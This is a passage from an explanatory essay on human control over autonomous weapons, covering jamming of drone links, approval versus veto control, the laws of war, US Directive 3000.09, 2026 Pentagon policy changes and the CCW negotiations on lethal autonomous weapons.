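An operator can stop a drone only while it can receive their commands, and the link is weakest near the target, where they need it most. A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is ten kilometres from its operator and one kilometre from an enemy jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal is 10² = 100 times stronger when it reaches the drone. As the drone approaches its target, it moves away from its operator and usually towards the jammers that protect the target.

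An army that loses many drones because their control links break has a strong reason to let software finish the attack. The mildest version is a semi-autonomous drone such as the Bumblebee, whose operator chooses the target but cannot change it once the link is lost. If the link breaks two kilometres from the target and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it arrives 72 seconds later. During that time, an ambulance could pull up beside the target vehicle, or the drone's tracking software could switch to a passing car.

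If jamming starts before anyone has found a target, the operator can't choose one in advance. The army then has to call off the attack or let the drone search for and choose a target by itself. Each side's jamming therefore pushes the other towards weapons that nobody can recall, even if neither side wanted them. Jamming also hides the results of the attack from the operator, who may then send another drone with the same fault.

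Armed forces can resist some of this pressure with cables, directional antennas or relay aircraft. These help until the enemy adapts. It will be hard to persuade a commander to wait for a link if waiting would lose the battle.

### Approval, veto or limits set beforehand

People who agree that humans should control weapons disagree about when that control should take place. Some want a person to approve every attack. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for this in close ground combat. In 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, and 20 hours into a battle he gave an order to fire that wounded two Rangers. He still wants a person to decide, because he thinks software lacks the understanding of people needed to judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that weapons may work without individual approval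 at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is less to confuse them.

Approval also slows down a fault that a whole fleet shares, as with the 200 drones. But a person is unlikely to catch an error that looks right to them too. In Ramos's case, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same place, and he believed them. He thinks software that compared the sensors and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, so his case equally supports using software to check human judgment. Approval also can't help when a weapon fails to fire, as at Dhahran.

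Others would let the weapon attack by itself while a person watches with the power to stop it. The best argument for this is defence against many missiles at once. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary there, because operators who had to approve each shot could be overwhelmed. A supervisor can also stop a malfunctioning gun after its first wrong shot, which would have prevented most of the harm in the example of the thousand guns.

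An operator who supervises a weapon and can only veto its attacks will usually miss the first error. If the operator is distracted, the attack goes ahead, whereas a weapon that needs approval would not attack. The operator's workload can also grow without anyone noticing. Someone who supervises 20 drones, each of which proposes an attack every five minutes, has 15 seconds for each proposal.

A third group argues that the important decisions come before launch, when a commander limits the kinds of target, the place and the time. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine to perform as they intend. They quote an American delegation's argument to the UN expert group that an operator "only reflexively pressing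 a button" to approve a weapon's proposals would exercise little judgement, if any. On this view, a commander who spends an afternoon studying a map with advisers may control a weapon better than an operator who has ten seconds at a screen.

The argument is strong where the target is distinctive and the area is empty, as with a warship far out at sea. But limits set beforehand can't adapt if, after launch, a family drives into the area or the soldiers there surrender.

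| Form of control | What happens if the operator is inattentive | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every attack | No attack, unless approval has become a reflex | Errors that also fool the person; failures to fire |
| Supervision with a veto | The attack goes ahead | The first error; errors faster than a person can react |
| Limits set beforehand | No effect after launch | Wrong targets inside the limits; changes after launch |

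Because these methods miss different errors, a weapon is safer with more than one. A drone could need an operator's approval while its link works and be restricted to a small empty area whenever the link fails. Approval is most reliable when the operator has minutes to decide and independent information. When the operator has only seconds and the machine's label, armed forces should assume that the operator will catch few errors and rely on limits that work without one.

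### The American debate in autumn 2026

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), names the erosion of human control over life-and-death decisions as one of the concerns and lists five witnesses, including researchers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told the members that human approval may not guarantee control. The studies by Hawley and by Douer and Meyer support this view, although the results from West Point suggest that training can help.

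Two weeks later, in a speech at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September, Hegseth said he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic weapons through all the armed services. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. According to Voice of America's Ukrainian service, Hegseth also promised mass production of drones and the fastest peacetime change to the military in modern history, and cited Ukraine's experience to argue for a force that can adapt quickly.

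Two days after the speech, Ramos published his essay on the website of West Point's Modern War Institute, so doubts about removing people from the decision weren't confined to human-rights groups. The plans went ahead, and in mid-October Hegseth said that each service would set up its own part of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). By early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

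A new command could improve human control if it kept operators in one job for a long career, which Hawley found the Army's Patriot units did not do. It could also weaken that control if the number of drones grew faster than the number of trained operators. With ten times as many drones and only twice as many operators, each operator would have a fifth as much time for each drone.

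## What do law and military policy require?

Countermeasures cost money and sometimes stop weapons that are working properly, so armed forces may leave them out unless they are required to include them. A treaty binds the states that join it, a national policy binds a country's own forces until its leaders change it, and a voluntary pledge is not binding. Apart from the old rules on mines and torpedoes, no treaty in force explicitly requires a countermeasure against a weapon's own programming errors. The most detailed public requirements are probably in an American policy, which the Pentagon can change on its own.

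### The duty to review a new weapon

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, has more than 170 member states, including Russia, China and most of Europe. Under Article 36, a member state that develops or acquires a new weapon has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and India haven't joined the protocol, but the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

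The protocol forbids indiscriminate attacks, so lawyers reviewing a weapon look mainly at whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. Suppose an army wants a drone for use around villages, and tests show that the drone attacks tractors almost as often as tanks. The lawyers should reject it for that use, whether the cause is a coding fault or poor training pictures. They might still approve it for use in an empty desert.

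Article 36 doesn't give a failure rate at which a weapon becomes unlawful. Under a 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, reviewers should consider the reliability of a weapon's targeting mechanism, including its failure rate. But the organisation's older commentary on the protocol bases the review on the weapon's normal, expected use. A drone that attacks a wrong vehicle once in 10,000 flights would probably pass, even if the fault could make a thousand drones malfunction on the same day. Reviewers also can't catch an error that the testers missed.

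Many lawyers think a state has to review a weapon again if a change affects how it chooses targets. This is manageable for a missile that gets new software every few years. If an army retrained its drones every week, its lawyers would have to approve a range of changes in advance or let most updates through without a review.

### The duty to take precautions in an attack

Article 57 of the same protocol requires the people who plan each attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. When choosing weapons and methods, they must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Most lawyers regard the core of these rules as customary law, which also binds the United States.

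Suppose a commander has two kinds of drone that are equally good at destroying a tank, but one attacks the wrong vehicle once in 100 flights and the other once in 1,000. The commander should use the second. Likewise, if 15 minutes is enough to find the tank, it's hard to justify letting a drone search over a village for two hours. Article 57 can therefore require a countermeasure in a particular attack, although it doesn't name any.

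How far Article 57 covers malfunctions depends largely on what people knew. If engineers discover a fault that endangers civilians, and commanders keep using the weapon as before, they probably violate the article. If nobody knew about the fault and everyone took reasonable precautions, there is generally no violation, regardless of how many people die. War crimes are even harder to establish, because most require intent or knowledge. Article 57 also protects only civilians, so it wouldn't have covered the soldiers at Dhahran or the military pilots whom Patriots shot down in 2003.

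The duty to cancel an attack can be read in two ways. Read narrowly, it applies only when somebody notices the mistake, so a commander who has lost contact with a drone can't violate it. Read more widely, it also bars armed forces from giving up a link to the drone that they could have kept, because without the link nobody could carry out the duty. The wider reading fits the article's purpose better. But many states define "feasible" as what is practically possible, taking military considerations into account, so an army facing constant jamming could argue that keeping a link wasn't feasible.

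### What the American directive demands

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, deals with failures much more directly. One of its stated purposes is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Its list of causes is broad enough to cover faults in data and training as well as coding errors. In the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It gives no number for those levels, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

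Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has to go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including an analysis of behaviour its designers didn't anticipate. After the first operational tests, testers must check that later changes haven't weakened critical safety features. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. The armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. Such monitoring might have caught the long running times behind the failure at Dhahran.

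These requirements apply however quickly the department buys a weapon, so they cover the fast purchasing route that worried the Pentagon's testers. But the directive leaves oversight of the standards to the Pentagon's test office, which has shrunk.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". For example, a drone that can no longer determine its position should break off the attack or get instructions from its operator. If its radio link has also failed, it can only break off.

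This does require a fail-safe, but the fail-safe works only for problems that the weapon can detect, and the weapon usually can't detect a wrong label.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy. Before development, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before the weapon enters service, they check that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings or data, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If its algorithms or targets later change substantially, it needs approval again.

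Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against missiles and other objects, when attacks come too fast or in large numbers
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other unmanned vehicles against objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

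A Patriot that protects an air base from missiles would probably qualify for the second exemption, as would a ship's Phalanx gun. So the kind of weapon with the best-documented record of fatal errors can avoid the highest level of review, though exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on testing and design.

The exemption is defensible because the targets are easy to describe and a long review could leave soldiers without protection. But it relies heavily on the supervisor. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and Hawley's work on Patriot crews gives reason to doubt that operators can always intervene in time.

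The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules. However, the whole directive is the department's own policy, so a defence secretary could rewrite it without asking Congress.

It also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons. That presumably excludes decision-support software such as Maven, even when officers order a strike within minutes of seeing its recommendations. An error like the one at Minab would then come under the department's general rules on AI and targeting.

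### What changed in Washington in 2026

In January, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfect AI. It appears to let a new board waive requirements that don't come from statute, such as Directive 3000.09. In April, the military revised its targeting doctrine, which guides staffs in choosing and checking targets. The doctrine is therefore more relevant to errors like the one at Minab than to faults inside a weapon.

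In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). His memorandum reportedly also told the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within months. People already disagreed about how much the policy should change. On one side, Tan (2026) thought the definitions needed only an update, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since replaced the 2023 directive, and so whether its rules on failures have become stricter or looser.

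A narrower rule on software took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and record which models they used. A person must review and approve any change AI makes to safety-critical functions. The rule covers national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, so it probably applies to weapons software.

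The instruction is a countermeasure only against coding faults, and its effect will depend on the reviewers. If AI writes ten times as much code and the number of reviewers stays the same, automation bias may lead them to approve the code without much checking.

Another memorandum speeds up approval of weapons that defend against drones, according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to reproduce a Pentagon announcement. Under the memorandum, officials have to treat delay as an operational risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and the services shouldn't repeat a safety review for the same weapon, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

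It makes sense not to examine the same gun twice, and soldiers can die while they wait for a defence against drones. But a material change can be hard to recognise. Unlike a new camera, which is easy to notice, a retrained image model can leave a weapon looking the same from the outside while causing it to make different mistakes.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The largest planned change is the command that Hegseth announced at Quantico. Vincent reports that an internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to reach an initial capability. The Pentagon was to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The memo's mission statement is about building cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and adapting them quickly. The memo doesn't mention failures, but it is only one page long, so the omission doesn't mean much yet.

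National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command under existing law, but that the budget and buying powers Hegseth described may require legislation. A Senate bill would authorise a similar command and let it run its own operational tests. Its testers would know the drones well, but they would work for the organisation that wants to use them, unlike testers in the Pentagon's existing test office.

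MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter of 19 October in which the project's leaders described how they would choose what to buy: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". Combat is the most realistic test and should quickly expose a drone that often misses, but it's much worse at finding rare errors, especially if nobody checks what each drone hit.

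### Britain and China

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British defence ministry's policy, doesn't rule out AI in weapons, but it requires human involvement that suits the context in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Systems must perform as expected within acceptable limits, and the ministry is supposed to keep testing them as they learn or move to new surroundings, which addresses distribution shift fairly directly. Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, which legally requires it to review its weapons. But the policy has no equivalent of the American rule that a weapon must stop or request input when it can't keep within its limits.

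In a 2022 working paper for the UN expert group, China said it wants to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It describes these by five characteristics: they are lethal, people have no control over them throughout their task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they are reliable and manageable and people can suspend them at any time.

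China's paper is stricter than the American directive in one respect, because it treats the ability to stop a weapon as a condition for accepting it. But the ban is very narrow. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, as the paper seems to imply, a maker could avoid the ban by adding an off switch, even one that jamming would disable. The paper is also a diplomatic position, and China hasn't published rules for its own forces as detailed as the American ones, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers have to build or test such a switch.

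| | Rule on testing | Rule on stopping | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed, including after changes | Stop or ask when the weapon can't keep within its limits | The department can waive the senior review or rewrite the policy |
| Britain | Continuing tests as systems or surroundings change | General human involvement | Leaves much to the judgement of officials |
| China | General calls for reliability | People must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon | A diplomatic paper, with few public rules for its forces |

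### Voluntary pledges

The closest thing to a shared standard is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of promises that the State Department launched in 2023 under President Biden. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. They agree that armed forces should test military AI throughout its life and have safeguards against failure, such as being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

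The declaration describes countermeasures against a system's own errors more clearly than any treaty. It has no inspectors or penalties, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. Even so, a government that has endorsed it may find it easier to require the same countermeasures in its contracts with arms makers. Support for pledges of this kind may be weakening. Only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain signed its final declaration, and the United States and China did not.

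### The UN experts' text

Countries have discussed binding rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's expert group spent three years drafting the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

Several demands in the drafts match known countermeasures. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, would have states anticipate a weapon's effects and limit where and how long it operates and how many attacks it makes. It also covers timely deactivation and self-destruct mechanisms. The group agreed on this wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was.

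A later draft, which the chair circulated in July 2026, would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) noted in a working paper on the draft that it would also require predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

Reliability is different from predictability. A drone may hit the right target in 99 flights out of 100 and still be unpredictable if nobody knows what causes the one failure. Another may mistake every truck covered in netting for a tank, which makes it unreliable, but a commander can plan around the error because it is predictable. After an accident, traceability would let investigators reconstruct what the weapon did. None of these terms has a numerical threshold, so each state would still decide how reliable a weapon must be.

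Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, welcomed the draft's combination of bans and regulations as a valuable framework. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The second rule would exclude objects such as houses, which become military targets only if fighters use them. Software would therefore not have to detect such use, which is one of its hardest tasks, but it could still mistake a tractor for a tank.

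The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to the chair's account in an automatic UN transcript. A document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows that a revised draft went out only the day before. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), which mostly summarises reporting by The Guardian, reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. The final wording on reliability and deactivation may also be weaker than in the drafts.

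### Why the states disagreed

By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with the support of 163 states. Such resolutions carry political weight but are not legally binding.

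Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters story carried by Al-Monitor (2026). The treaty's supporters reply that the law places duties on people and states, and that it may leave nobody accountable when a machine makes the choice.

The supporters seem to have a slightly stronger argument on programming errors. Articles 36 and 57 already cover a weapon that often errs and a fault that commanders know about. They are much less clear about a rare, unknown fault, and they don't plainly require anyone to build in a way to stop the weapon. A treaty could fill those gaps, but if it required weapons to be "reliable" without saying how reliable, governments would keep disagreeing about the same cases.

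### The mandate of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Its decision grew weaker during the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed words. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both phrases had been removed.

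According to Løvold, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group's earlier mandate, recorded by the CCW (2025), was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The experts can now write the instrument itself, which is some progress. They have two years and can recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. She acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument completed by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one. Løvold, whose publisher favours a treaty, thinks the process gives Russia and the United States a veto over any move to binding rules.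 They do have one, as does every other member, because all 128 have to agree.

Accounts differ on how much Washington is to blame. Løvold holds both the United States and Russia responsible. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary, diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately stalled while the Americans looked for a compromise. The summary also reports that more than 100 states wanted new law, and that China, Ukraine and Iran were among those that supported a protocol or were willing to. It lists Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement, though reports conflict on the last three.

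Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 both came about this way after talks within the CCW disappointed their supporters. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, so a treaty made this way could have clear rules on deactivation and still not apply to the largest makers of autonomous weapons.

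### Agreements for accidents between states

Even armed forces that reject a treaty have an interest in keeping a malfunction from starting a war. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile, apparently unarmed, that came down in Pakistan. Nobody died and Pakistan didn't retaliate, but its government had to guess what the launch meant until India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later. India first blamed a technical malfunction. It later blamed officers who hadn't followed procedures, and dismissed three of them.

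If an autonomous drone crosses a border and attacks a patrol, the country that was attacked can't tell from the wreckage whether someone ordered the attack. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement for such cases, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In that agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together and arranged regular meetings between their navies to discuss incidents. An agreement on autonomous weapons could require a government to report a malfunction within an hour and say where its other drones of that type are.

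The government receiving the report would still have to decide whether to believe it, because a state could describe a deliberate attack as a software error. It could partly check the claim by seeing whether the drones' owner recalled or grounded the rest of the fleet and accepted help shooting down any that didn't respond. An owner that had really lost control should be willing to do both. This depends on the owner being able to detect the malfunction and send commands to its weapons, so an agreement works best alongside recorders and a working off switch.

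On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American delegation in Geneva later said that Trump and Xi had also discussed human control over autonomous weapons at an Asia-Pacific summit, according to RBC-Ukraine. The channel is a first step, but it isn't clear whether it covers weapons, who would answer a call, or how soon either side would have to report a fault.
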